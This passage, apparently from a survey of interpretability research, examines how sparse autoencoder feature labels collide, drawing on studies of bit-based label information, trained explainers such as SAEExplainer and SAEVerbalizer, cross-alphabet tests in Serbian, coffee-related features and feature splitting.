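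This evidence shows that features connected with grammatical number can differ in which words activate them, whether they use context and how long they stay active. A two-word label conveys none of these properties. The evidence doesn't establish how many of the 101 features differ in an important way.

### Measuring the loss in bits

McCann measures, in bits, how much a label narrows down which feature it refers to. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of *N* equally likely features takes log₂ *N* bits, so one of eight takes 3 bits and one of 722 takes 9.50.

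The mutual information between feature and label is the number of those bits that the label supplies. It is the same quantity that Miller and Alexander borrowed from research on colour words. Because each feature here has exactly one label and all features count equally, it simplifies to

*I* = log₂ *N* − sum over labels of (*n* / *N*) × log₂ *n*,

where *n* is the number of features with a given label. The sum is the average number of bits still needed after someone has read the label.

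Suppose an SAE has eight features. Four are labelled "plural nouns", two "past tense" and two "commas". Without labels, it takes 3 bits to identify one of the eight features. If the label is "plural nouns", four candidates remain and it takes 2 more bits to choose between them. With either of the other labels, two candidates remain and it takes 1 more bit. The average still needed is ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 bits, so the labels supply 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 bits.

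The result depends on how evenly the features are divided among the labels. If six features were called "plural nouns" and the other two labels had one feature each, identifying a feature from its label would take another ¾ × log₂ 6, or 1.94, bits on average. The three labels would then supply only 1.06 bits.

Three labels can supply at most log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, however they are used, and *k* labels can supply at most log₂ *k*. If *p* is the share of features that have a given label, reading that label supplies log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a rare label is more informative than a common one. The information *I* is the average of log₂(1/*p*) over all features. The average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average, so *I* can't exceed the logarithm of the average of 1/*p*. Each label contributes *p* × 1/*p* = 1 to that average, so the average is *k* and the limit is log₂ *k*.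 Labels reach this limit only if each applies to the same number of features.

McCann found that the labels supply 6.65 of the 9.50 bits needed to identify one of the 722 features, so 2.85 bits are lost. A set of 235 labels can supply at most 7.88 bits, so 1.62 bits would have been lost even if the experts had used every label equally often. The other 1.23 bits were lost because they used some labels far more than others. The label "plural nouns", which 101 features share, accounts for 101/722 × log₂ 101 = 0.93 bits, about a third of the total loss.

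McCann summarizes this by saying that the average label resolves only 70% of a feature's identity. The percentage is correct as a ratio of bits, but it can sound better than it is because bits are logarithmic. The missing 2.85 bits equal the uncertainty of a choice between about seven equally likely features. Someone who reads a label and guesses at random among the features that carry it will be right 33% of the time, which is the number of labels divided by the number of features. A cluster of *n* features contains the right one with probability *n*/722, and the guess then succeeds with probability 1/*n*, so each of the 235 clusters contributes 1/722 whatever its size.

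McCann also states that ignoring collisions inflates the reported interpretability of features by about a third of the bits needed to identify one, which is the 2.85 missing bits as a share of 9.50. Published scores wouldn't necessarily fall by a third, because they mostly measure how well a label predicts a feature's activity, not how well it identifies that feature. McCann proposes new scores that would penalise shared labels directly.

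Short phrases leave room for many more labels than the experts used. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows a billion three-word phrases. If only one in 500 were a sensible label, there would still be enough for each of the 1.9 million features in the SAEs that Marks and colleagues used to have its own. McCann attributes the collisions to there being far fewer short descriptions than features, but the log₂ *k* limit applies only to the labels that people actually used. The shortage came from how the experts chose labels. They could have avoided many collisions by adding a word or two, provided they knew how the features differed.

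### The average size of a collision

The abstract of McCann's paper reports that the average label applies to 3.07 features, which is 722 divided by 235. A typical feature shares its label with more than two others, which is higher than the average implies because the average counts each label once, and the 129 labels that apply to a single feature pull it down.

Class sizes show the same effect. Suppose a school has one class of 90 pupils and nine classes of 10. The average class has 18 pupils, but half the pupils are in the class of 90. If each pupil reports the size of their class, the average answer is 50.

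The corresponding average for features is the sum of *n*² over all labels, divided by 722. The "plural nouns" cluster alone contributes 101 × 101 / 722 = 14.1, and the other clusters whose sizes McCann published bring the average above 20. So if a reader picks a feature at random, more than 20 features will, on average, carry its label.

That average has the opposite weakness, because one cluster, "plural nouns", dominates it. For the other 621 features, the average cluster size is still at least 6.8. The figure of about seven from the bits calculation is probably the most useful single summary, because taking logarithms reduces the influence of very large clusters.

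All of these figures also depend on the number of labelled features. If exactly two features share a label and a researcher keeps a random half of the set, each remaining feature will have lost its partner about half the time. The collision rate therefore falls, even though the labels are as specific as before. Labelling more features from the same tasks in the same style would probably raise the rate above 82.1%. Comparing two sets of labels is fair only if the sets contain similar numbers of features.

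### Repetition across layers

McCann notes that a model may represent the same concept in several layers, which would explain some of the repeated features. Of the 106 shared labels, 60 (56.6%) apply to features in more than one layer. If the features that share a label all represent the same concept, the label accurately describes the model.

We have good reason to expect this in the residual stream. Each layer adds to the running total, so what an early layer writes remains unless a later layer cancels it. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) compared the activations of neighbouring layers over 10 million tokens and found them more similar in larger models. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which most residual stream features changed relatively little from layer to layer.

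*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a circuit in which the concept "-self", as in "herself", appears in five consecutive layers, as feature 15186 in layer 8, 9592 in layer 9, 2985 in layer 10, 6368 in layer 11 and 20726 in layer 12. McCann would count five features labelled "-self" as one collision cluster. Treating them as one feature would lose very little information about what the model represents. Choosing where to intervene would still require knowing the layer, which each feature's identifier already gives.

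Repetition across layers can't account for the whole "plural nouns" cluster. Marks and colleagues used 97 SAEs, so the cluster's 101 features could not each come from a different one. The cluster also covers only 18 places. If each place is a single SAE, each SAE has between five and six "plural nouns" features on average. Features in the same SAE are not copies that a later layer inherited from an earlier one. They may divide plural nouns by subject or by word, or the split may be arbitrary, and the shared label doesn't show which.

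The other 46 labels are each shared by features within a single layer, so the argument about inheritance from earlier layers does not apply to them. Some of these collisions could still be harmless, because the residual stream after a layer includes what that layer's MLP adds, and two SAEs could detect the same information in the MLP's output and in the residual stream.

Two "plural nouns" features are also more likely to be equivalent if they are in neighbouring layers than if one is in the embeddings and the other is near the output. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* reports that early features often respond to characteristics of words, such as their first letters, while later ones are more abstract and guide the model's behaviour. McCann leaves separating harmless collisions from harmful ones to future work.

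Pooling the two models in the headline figures creates another kind of harmless collision. If a label applies to one feature in Pythia and one in Gemma, both count towards the 82.1%, even though a researcher who studies only one model would never confuse them. Separate rates for each model would be more informative, and their average over all 722 features could not exceed the pooled rate.

### Labels that match in meaning but not in spelling

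Counting only exact matches pushes the estimate the other way. McCann's method treats "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" as different labels, though many readers would take them to mean the same thing. The effect can be large, since near-duplicates far outnumbered exact ones among Toponymy's names for the category theory clusters.

Merging all similar labels before counting would also create errors. To a linguist, "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" can describe different things, as feature 13561 shows. In "the secretaries near the car", the noun is one word and the noun phrase is five. The wording alone doesn't show whether the experts intended that difference each time they wrote "NPs", so the number of collisions depends partly on who reads the labels.

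Marks and colleagues warn that labels may also vary with the annotator and the task. The volunteers who rated features also wrote descriptions, and they often named a subject, such as "text about politics", while overlooking a grammatical pattern such as plural nouns. If they had labelled all 722 features, there might have been fewer labels about plurals and more about subjects. The information measure would not show which set of labels was more accurate. Labelling each feature with its own number, for example, would supply all 9.50 bits without explaining any of the features.

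### A discrepancy in the number of features

McCann's figures are slightly inconsistent. The paper gives counts of 470 and 277 for the two parts of the data, which add up to 747. Removing the one duplicate the paper mentions leaves 746 features, 24 more than the total of 722, and the paper does not explain the difference.

Most of the features would still share a label after a correction. If the 24 features belong in the set and each has a label of its own, the share of features in collisions falls to 593 out of 746, or 79%. If each instead matches a different label that had previously applied to only one feature, the share rises to 641 out of 746, or 86%. Citing exact percentages would require first recounting the labels that Marks and colleagues released.

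### From human labels to machine labels

Most feature labels in public databases come from language models. McCann expects these labels to collide even more often than the experts' labels, but the paper does not test this.

Explainers might repeat labels more often than the experts did, because the experts saw features together in a circuit and could have noticed a repeated label, which an explainer usually can't. But the experts also wanted to group features by function, which an explainer doesn't try to do, so its labels might repeat less often. Explainers also tend to write longer labels. The label about feminine pronouns from Paulo and colleagues' pipeline has ten words, while the experts' labels averaged about three. Two ten-word labels will rarely match exactly, even if they mean the same thing.

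An exact-match count could therefore make machine labels look much more distinctive than they are. Testing McCann's prediction requires measuring how similar two labels are in meaning, and evidence that the features differ. *SAEExplainer* (2026) does this by comparing the similarity of features' decoder directions with the similarity of their machine-written labels.

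## Machine-written labels for features that point in different directions

McCann counted only exact matches among hand-written labels. In *SAEExplainer*, published in June 2026, Jingyi He and colleagues compared the meanings of machine-written labels to look for features with similar labels but very different decoder directions.

They sampled 2,000 features from an SAE for layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and compared three labels for each. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote Neuronpedia's default label. The newer and stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the second label, also from Neuronpedia. SAEExplainer, a model the team had trained to label features, wrote the third.

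### Counting similar labels on dissimilar features

The 2,000 features form 1,999,000 pairs. For every pair, the team computed the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions and the cosine similarity of the two labels' embeddings. They called the 10% of pairs with the least similar directions "vector-distant", which gives 199,900 pairs. They then counted how many of these were also among the 10% of all pairs with the most similar labels:

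collision rate = (distant pairs with labels in the most similar 10%) / (all distant pairs).

If label similarity were unrelated to direction similarity, the rate among distant pairs would be 10%, the same as among all pairs. A good explainer should produce a lower rate, provided that features with distant directions differ in meaning.

| Labels | Collision rate | Distant pairs with similar labels | Average label similarity of distant pairs |
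|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia default | 15.92% | about 31,800 | 0.475 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.66% | about 13,300 | 0.406 |
| SAEExplainer | 3.74% | about 7,500 | 0.383 |

The default labels did worse than chance, because features with distant directions were more likely than an average pair to have similar labels. About three-quarters of the improvement from the default labels to SAEExplainer's came with the switch to Claude, which needed no special training. Neuronpedia offers several labelling methods, so both the prompts and the models may have differed.

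The rate is not a strict count of label collisions, because the most similar 10% of pairs matches the average feature with about 200 others, and a reader could tell many of those labels apart. The cut-off is also relative to each explainer's own labels. If an explainer made all its labels vaguer by the same amount, the ranking of pairs and the rate would stay the same. The average similarity in the last column would rise, which makes it a useful second measure, although a few hundred identical labels would hardly affect an average over 199,900 pairs.

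### How stock phrases make labels alike

Feature 32699 responds to code that controls the layout of web pages, and feature 14512 responds to code that sets up databases. Their directions are far apart. Neuronpedia's default labels are "Technical terms related to web development and design" and "Technical terms related to databases and software development". The labels differ somewhat, but both begin with "Technical terms related to", and web development is a kind of software development, so the second label would fit either feature.

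SAEExplainer's label for the first feature mentions HTML and CSS, the languages that define a page's structure and appearance. Its label for the second mentions functions that create and fill databases in Laravel, a tool for building websites. These labels are longer than the default ones, but they are easier to tell apart mostly because they name what each feature responds to. Even labels as short as "HTML and CSS" and "Laravel database code" would distinguish the features better than the default labels do.

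A stock phrase can strongly affect the collision rate because the test counts pairs. If 250 features have labels built on the same phrase, they form 31,125 pairs, nearly as many as the total count for the default labels, but only some of those pairs would have distant directions. If explainers used the phrase without regard to direction, it would push the rate towards 10% but not past it. A rate of nearly 16% means that similar labels were concentrated among features with distant directions, though the reason is not clear from the two examples.

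An explainer has to write a label even when a feature's examples have little in common, and it may then produce a phrase that fits almost any text. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) inspected 200 random features from an SAE for Gemma 3 27B. For 155, the strongest examples showed no coherent pattern. Neuronpedia's label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and an accurate label. Two different features may get the same vague label because the explainer found no pattern in either.

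Default labels can also make similar features look different. Features 9706 and 18653 have similar directions and respond to "has" and "have". SAEExplainer's labels include both verbs. The default label for 18653 includes "have", but the one for 9706 is "Phrases indicating possession or ownership", so a search of the default labels for the verb would probably find only one of the two features.

### Testing a label before accepting it

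An explainer can check for an over-broad label by writing new texts that fit the label and measuring whether the feature is active on them. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this repeatedly. GPT-5 reads the ten examples that activate a feature most strongly and proposes several labels. It then writes a test sentence for each label, receives the feature's activation on that sentence, and accepts, rejects or revises the label.

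Neuronpedia's label described one feature in Qwen3-4B as responding to negative contractions ending in "n't". The feature was inactive on "won't" and "don't", and the system narrowed the label to "can't". If the dictionary had contained separate features for "can't" and "won't", the original label would have fit both equally well.

The researchers also used GPT-5 for the Neuronpedia labels, so the comparison isolates the effect of testing. They measured generative accuracy, the share of sentences written from a label on which the feature reaches at least half its recorded maximum. Average generative accuracy over twelve layers in three models rose from 0.30 to 0.59. The correlation between predicted and actual activations on existing texts rose much less, from 0.64 to 0.71. A label can therefore describe known examples fairly well and still be too broad to use for writing new ones. The sample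 was small, at ten features per layer, and the system had practised the task that generative accuracy measures.

SAEExplainer uses activations in training, so that the finished explainer can write a label without testing it. It starts as the instruction-tuned version of the model under study, which has had extra training in following requests. The program adds a feature's decoder direction to the explainer's own activations at a placeholder in the prompt, scaled to match the activations already there. The explainer receives no example texts. For layer 15 of Llama, training had three stages:

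1. The explainer learned to reproduce Neuronpedia's default labels for 20,000 features.
2. For 10,000 other features, it wrote six candidate labels each. Another language model wrote four short texts from each candidate, and the team ran these through Llama. A candidate's score was the feature's highest activation on any of its four texts.
3. The team paired the best candidate with a near miss and trained the explainer to prefer the winner. They then repeated the second and third stages with the improved explainer.

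The near miss was the highest-scoring candidate at least 15% below the winner. If the six scores are 8, 7.5, 6.5, 3, 1 and 0, the 7.5 label is too close to the winner, so the explainer learns to prefer the 8 label to the 6.5 label. Training on a near miss teaches the explainer how a plausible label falls short, whereas a label that scored 0 might be obviously wrong.

The training method, direct preference optimization, minimises

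loss = −log σ(β × [log(*p*(*w*)/*p*₀(*w*)) − log(*p*(*l*)/*p*₀(*l*))]),

where *w* is the winner and *l* the near miss, *p* is the probability that the explainer gives a label, and *p*₀ is the probability that it gave before this round of training. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the explainer may move from its starting point. The loss falls as the winner becomes more likely relative to the near miss.

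On layer 15, generative accuracy was 34% for the default labels, 56% for Claude's and 58% for SAEExplainer's. Training can correct errors like the one in the default label for a feature in Gemma 2 9B. That label described web development and programming instructions, but a text about an HTML button, written from the label, did not activate the feature. SAEExplainer's label described the core library of Dart, a programming language, and a text written from it produced an activation of 135.5, well above the highest value in Neuronpedia's records, 80.6.

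### Sharper triggers and broader meaning

The reward depends only on the highest activation, so a label can get the maximum score by describing one thing that strongly activates the feature, even if the feature also responds to much else. The reward also does not depend on whether the texts activate other features. Optimising for it can therefore replace an over-broad label with one that is too narrow, and the narrow label will look distinctive in a collision test.

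The team found signs of this when they varied the number of candidates per feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 9B. As the number rose from two to six to ten, generative accuracy increased, but labels became worse at describing a feature's effect on the model's output. To test how well a label described that effect, they steered the model by raising the feature's activation while the model generated text, and did the same with two random features. A judge model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label.

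They think choosing labels for maximum activation narrows the labels' meaning. That fits the reward, but they did not test it directly, and most scores changed little with the number of candidates. They settled on six candidates as a compromise.

SAEExplainer described a feature in Llama as responding to film titles that contain "Hates". GPT-5 labelled the same feature as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", and a text written from that label failed to activate it. SAEExplainer's label is clearly closer. But even if a text full of such film titles activates the feature, that doesn't show whether the feature needs a film title or would also respond to an ordinary sentence like "she hates Mondays".

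### What distance between directions can show

The collision test assumes that features with distant directions should have different labels. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) offers a good argument for using directions. It treats features with nearly identical directions as redundant because the direction specifies what a feature represents.

But a separate set of weights, the encoder, determines when a feature is active, so two features with distant directions could be active on mostly the same texts. An explainer that reads only those texts would reasonably give the two features similar labels, and the test would penalize it for doing so.

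Distant directions also need not be opposite, and many of the distant pairs may be barely further apart than an average pair. Each direction in Llama 3.1 8B consists of 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large are almost always close to a right angle. If all the directions were random, the most distant 10% would be the pairs with a cosine similarity below about −0.02, where −1 means exactly opposite. Real features are not random, so the true cut-off is probably different.

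Features that point in opposite directions may be closely related. A standard SAE allows only positive activations, and Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that this splits a two-sided concept, such as male and female, into separate features. They built an SAE that also allows negative activations. In sentences that differed in only one word, one of its features was positive on "man" and negative on "woman". If a standard SAE has two opposed features for this contrast, accurate labels for them, such as "words for men" and "words for women", will be similar, and under the collision test that similarity would count as a fault.

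Exact opposites are too rare to explain the results. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes features whose encoder and decoder weights are both nearly opposite to another feature's. Even if every one of the 32,768 features had an opposite, a random sample of 2,000 would contain only about 61 complete pairs, compared with 199,900 distant pairs in the test. Looser contrasts between whole families of features might matter more. If they are common, the ideal collision rate is above zero, and an explainer that exaggerates differences could score below that ideal.

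The three sets of labels covered the same distant pairs, so the differences between their rates come from the labels. However, SAEExplainer has a built-in advantage because it labels each feature from its direction alone. Distant directions will therefore tend to produce different labels, whether or not the labels are right. Claude's labels came from texts, and the similarity of texts doesn't have to match the similarity of directions.

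A test with people avoids this problem because it doesn't use directions. Three annotators each read labels for 50 features. For each label, they chose between a text that strongly activated the feature and a similar text on which it was inactive. They averaged 31 correct answers with the default labels, 37 with GPT-5's, 41 with Claude's and 44 with SAEExplainer's. Guessing would give 25. This supports the ranking in the collision test. The default labels helped people surprisingly little, and SAEExplainer's labels led to only three more correct answers than Claude's.

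### Labels written from directions alone

SAEVerbalizer, which Meng and colleagues published in August 2026, also writes a label from a decoder direction without reading any texts. They trained it only to imitate existing labels. They selected 48,000 Gemma 3 27B features from Neuronpedia that another language model judged to have a consistent pattern in their examples and a specific label. This filtering should reduce the number of vague labels that SAEVerbalizer learns to copy.

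For features the model had not seen, its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's 52% of the time on a general set of 1,000 that met the training standard and 56% of the time on 1,000 that met a stricter one. Agreement reached 81% on 200 features from the start of the dictionary, where the SAE's training method tends to place the most important features. Before training, the same model agreed on less than 3% in every set, so it had learned to get useful information from the directions.

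These scores reveal little about collisions because the judge was told to accept a label if it was a subset or superset of the reference, or strongly associated with it. Under this rule, "Software" would match "Laravel database code", and a single broad label could match the references for many different features.

Some of SAEVerbalizer's published labels are more specific than Neuronpedia's. For a feature that is active on "nasty", Neuronpedia's label describes bad or unpleasant things, while SAEVerbalizer wrote "nasty". For a feature that is active on "forever", SAEVerbalizer wrote "forever" instead of a phrase about lasting and eternal states. The researchers selected these examples to illustrate differences, so the examples don't show how often SAEVerbalizer's label is better.

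The team also reversed some directions by replacing each vector with its negative. The results rarely looked like opposites. "Lessons learned" became "lesson plan", and "recent events" became "dates and years". This suggests that opposed directions can share a subject, which weakens the case for treating them as unrelated.

In other examples, features with nearly perpendicular directions still got similar labels. Two features with a cosine similarity of 0.09 were labelled "lessons learned" and "lessons", and SAEVerbalizer labelled the reverse of both directions "lesson plan". Another pair, with a similarity of 0.002, was labelled "accessing information or services" and "more information". The features may share a subject, the explainer may have a limited stock of phrases, or the split between the features may be arbitrary. We can't tell which from the labels alone. Even an explainer given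 the exact direction can lose the distinction when it writes a label of a few words.

No one has directly compared SAEVerbalizer and SAEExplainer. Meng and colleagues used different models and SAEs, and could not find a public copy of the trained SAEExplainer. Both explainers started from Neuronpedia's labels, so either may have inherited their mistakes and recurring phrasing.

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, raise the more general concern that a description may reflect what the explainer knows about the world instead of what the studied model represents. Their system receives a direction and writes example texts, which anyone can check by running them through the model. Sets of eight texts activated 89% of the SAE features held out of training. But the labels an explainer wrote from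 those texts were worse than labels based on texts from an ordinary collection. Texts that strongly activate a feature are evidently not enough to show an explainer where the feature's limits are.

### One concept in two scripts

Even a specific label may leave out the range of texts it applies to. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A program can convert one into the other without changing a word. If a feature responds to a concept, it should respond the same way in either alphabet.

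Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Gemma 3 27B. Karne tested features that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version, which suggests that they respond to meaning. Of these, Karne kept the ones whose Neuronpedia labels described a subject, such as "diseases and conditions", and excluded those with labels about spelling or language. Karne counted a miss when a remaining feature was inactive on another version of the same sentence.

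| Version of the sentence | Misses at layer 16 | Misses at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded English | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Original Russian | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, features missed the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as the Latin one, but layer 16 showed no clear difference. The pattern was nearly the same whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller Google model, wrote the labels, so a stronger explainer did not solve this problem. Karne suggests that features work best on the forms of language most common in the model's training data, where Serbian Cyrillic was probably scarce.

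The gap between Serbian and the other languages may be somewhat inflated, because Karne selected features that were active in English and Russian. This selection does not affect the comparison between the two alphabets. Karne also checked activations only at the last token of each sentence, so some features counted as misses may have been active earlier in the sentence.

Karne checked 60 misses by hand and found that 92% of the labels at least partly described the feature's strongest examples. But the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences that the feature missed. In the rest, the feature had been active on the English and Russian versions for some reason that the label did not mention. So some labels leave out that the feature works only in certain languages, while others leave out part of what the feature responds to in any language.

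Either omission can produce a label collision. In layer 53, Claude labelled feature 12994 "policy and government" and feature 4334 "Government and governmental institutions". In the one sentence that Karne printed for each feature, 12994 was inactive only on the Serbian Cyrillic version and 4334 only on the Serbian Latin version. This is far too little evidence to show that the features divide Serbian by alphabet, but someone who read only the labels would have no reason to check.

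Karne notes that a related, more general feature may activate when the expected one does not. Someone monitoring a model for a dangerous subject might see two features with the same label, monitor only one, and miss the subject in the language that only the other covers. Karne proposes giving explainers examples in several languages and flagging features that respond inconsistently to translations, but neither remedy has been tested yet.

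## Features with the same label: when they differ and when they do not

Features with the same label may respond to different things, or an SAE may have split one concept between them arbitrarily. Researchers have found examples of both, and distinguishing the two cases often took more than a quick look at the texts that activate the features.

### More than 150 features for coffee

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined a public set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, with one SAE for each of the model's 32 layers and 32,768 features in each SAE. More than 150 features had labels that mention coffee. Three of these, in layers 6, 19 and 29, had the label "references to coffee". The published list contains other exact matches, such as four features in layers 16, 28, 29 and 31 with the label "references to coffee and coffee-related establishments".

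Layer 18 alone has five coffee features. The researchers wrote a list of ten terms to suit each feature's label, such as "Barista" and "Latte art" for the label about cafés, and measured how active every feature was on every list. If the labels distinguished the features, each feature should have been the most active of the five on its own list. This was true for two of the five lists, while one would be expected by chance.

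They concluded that the labels are a poor guide to which feature is which. But the features did differ. Feature 28590 was inactive on the whole list of wines and coffee drinks, while feature 15276 was more active on that list than any of the others. In layer 27, two features with similar labels were both active on "arabica" and "roastery", but only one was active on "espresso" and "latte".

The lists contained only single words and short phrases, which made them a poor test of at least one feature. Feature 7546 in layer 18 has a label about drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", but it mostly responds to words that follow "cup of" or "drank". It was active on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" by itself.

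The team also steered the model with each feature and had it continue the text "My favorite drink is". Without steering, its continuations included a margarita and a mojito. The coefficient in the table is how much of the feature's decoder direction the team added to the activations.

| Feature and subject of its label | Coefficient 2 | Coefficient 10 | Coefficient 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9463, coffee and related terms | coffee | coffee, Starbucks | "beans", "grounds", "grinder" |
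| 15276, coffee-related experiences | coffee | coffee, a French press | "brew", "flavor", "cup" |
| 17350, cafés and coffee culture | coffee | coffee, a chai latte | a place to sit and read |
| 7546, drinks, particularly wine and coffee | margarita, mojito | wine, beer | "wine", "water", "tea" |
| 28590, coffee and its cultural significance | margarita, mojito | a "dark roast" that turns out to be tea | "tea", "estate", "grade" |

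At a coefficient of 2, the first three features look interchangeable, and all three texts begin with nearly the same sentence about drinking coffee black. Stronger steering separates them into the topics of coffee beans, brewing and cafés. Someone who chose feature 28590 by its label to make a model write about coffee would also get a lot of text about tea. At a coefficient of 5, the model wrote that it drinks coffee in the morning, then moved on to green, white and rooibos tea. At higher coefficients, it used tea-trade vocabulary.

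### When the steering is too strong

Some of the apparent differences between features may come from the steering itself. The same coefficient had very different effects across the three features labelled "references to coffee". The layer 6 feature reduced the text to repetitions of "coffee" at a coefficient of 5. The layer 19 feature produced fluent sentences about coffee at 5 and 10, but the text broke down at 30. With the layer 29 feature, the text still expressed a preference for a margarita at 5, discussed coffee fluently from 10 to 30, and broke down at 50.

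Ronge and colleagues present this as evidence that features with identical labels behave differently. But they also found that the coffee features' activations are larger in deeper layers, so a coefficient of 5 probably disturbs layer 6 much more than layer 29. All three features may have much the same effect once the coefficient is adjusted for depth.

There is better evidence that the layer 29 feature is different. It was inactive on a passage about espresso and cappuccino, where "coffee" is a single token, but active on the token "coff" in a passage about coffee shops and coffins. When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature therefore seems to respond to a string of letters. An explainer's label can capture this kind of pattern, since the label of one layer 1 feature mentions "coffee and coffins".

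Very strong steering also produces text the model would not normally write. At a coefficient of 50, the output for all five layer 18 features was a jumble of word fragments, code and characters from other scripts. Recognisable fragments may still indicate which words a direction promotes, but they are weak evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use. The evidence that feature 28590 promotes tea is stronger because tea appeared while the text was still fluent.

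Chance could explain some of the odder results. When the team steered with a feature for tennis, the favourite sport in the model's output changed from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1 and to tennis at 2. Steering with a feature about coffee and health produced coffee at 5 and "a simple cup of hot tea" at 6. The team printed one 70-token continuation for each setting, and the unsteered continuation of "My favorite drink is" differs between two of their tables. The change to soccer might have happened without the tennis feature, so several samples per setting would be more convincing.

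### Three kinds of base64

In 2023, Anthropic trained SAEs of several sizes on the same small one-layer language model and found a set of similar features whose differences were real but hard to see. The SAE with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 4,096 features had three, which together seemed to cover the same text as the single feature, and the SAE with 16,384 features had many more. Anthropic called this feature splitting.

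Feature 2357 in the medium-sized SAE was mainly active on letters in base64 strings, and feature 2364 on digits. Both promoted mostly the same next tokens, except that the digit feature promoted digits much less. This is because the tokenizer encodes "89" as one token, so if "8" appears as a token by itself, the next character can't be a digit. Distinguishing letters from digits therefore helps the model predict the next token, even in a random string.

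The researchers could not at first find a rule for the third feature, 1544, but then noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. They decoded the strings that activated each of the three features most strongly and found that only those for feature 1544 contained stretches of readable text.

The label "base64 strings" fits all three features. An explainer could probably tell letters from digits by looking at the active tokens, but it would have to decode the strings to understand feature 1544. Without decoding, the boundary would have looked arbitrary, so failing to find a rule is only weak evidence that none exists.

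Splitting can also separate features by their effects. The smallest SAE had a feature for "the" in mathematical writing, which promoted general words like "denominator" and "theorem". In a larger SAE, the feature for "the" in machine learning promoted "dataset" and "classifier", and the one for abstract algebra promoted "quotient" and "subgroup". One of the larger SAEs had more than a hundred features that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. Labelling them all "the" would lose distinctions that the model uses to predict the next word.

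Anthropic conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would contain an ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries summarise this set. On this view, splitting mostly adds detail. But Zhang and Wang point out that if a dictionary has more features than there are concepts to represent, the extra features must be unused or redundant.

### Splits that experts could not justify

Kim and colleagues designed DECODE partly to find splits with no conceptual boundary, such as the one between "state" and other words beginning with "sta". The system first looks for pairs of features with similar decoder directions, using a default cosine similarity threshold of 0.40. An expert then reads examples for the two features side by side and decides whether the split makes sense. Features that pass this stage then have their labels checked. Three experts divided the 16,384 features into groups with the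 help of classifiers.

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting: no clear boundary between two features | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Well explained: the labels fit the examples | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Missed syntax: the labels omit a shared spelling or word form | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context: the labels omit a shared topic or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
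| Noisy activation: the examples have no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |

Incoherent splits make up less than 0.4% of the features in every column, but most features were never compared side by side, so that figure is misleading for someone who already has a suspicious pair. The experts read 59, 79 and 59 pairs and put 26, 16 and 14 features in this category by hand, so they judged at least 13, 8 and 7 of the pairs incoherent, or between 10% and 22%. The system selected the pairs for inspection, so these aren't rates for all similar features, but they do suggest that arbitrary splits are a realistic possibility when two directions are close.

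The totals for all categories are rough. Kim and colleagues scored the results against their reference set on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights the five categories equally. The experts' judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifiers' scored 0.23 to 0.29. Treating every feature above the similarity threshold as an incoherent split found 77% of the incoherent splits in the reference set, far more than the experts found. But this rule would also include the base64 features if their directions were close enough.

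If two noisy features share a vague label, a better label could not give the reader more information unless the features follow a hidden rule, as feature 1544 did. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that polysemantic features, and features best described by their output, may need a separate category.

The gap at "state" resembles a known problem called feature absorption, in which a feature appears to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions that another feature covers. This plausibly happens because training rewards an SAE for keeping few features active. If the direction for "state" already includes what the model represents about words beginning with "sta", the broader feature can stay inactive on "state" with no loss of accuracy. This leaves one fewer feature active, but anyone who uses the broader feature to detect every word beginning with "sta" will miss "state".

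### How much depends on the random seed

A boundary between features, like a split between topics, may disappear after retraining. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same texts in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They matched each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, once by decoder direction and once by encoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both methods gave the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

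SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features. Smaller SAEs trained on Pythia 160M shared 42%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in one had no match in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries shared fewer features, and longer training raised the overlap.

Some features had clear meanings even though they had no match in the SAE from the other run. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label had a detection score of 0.865, but its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10.

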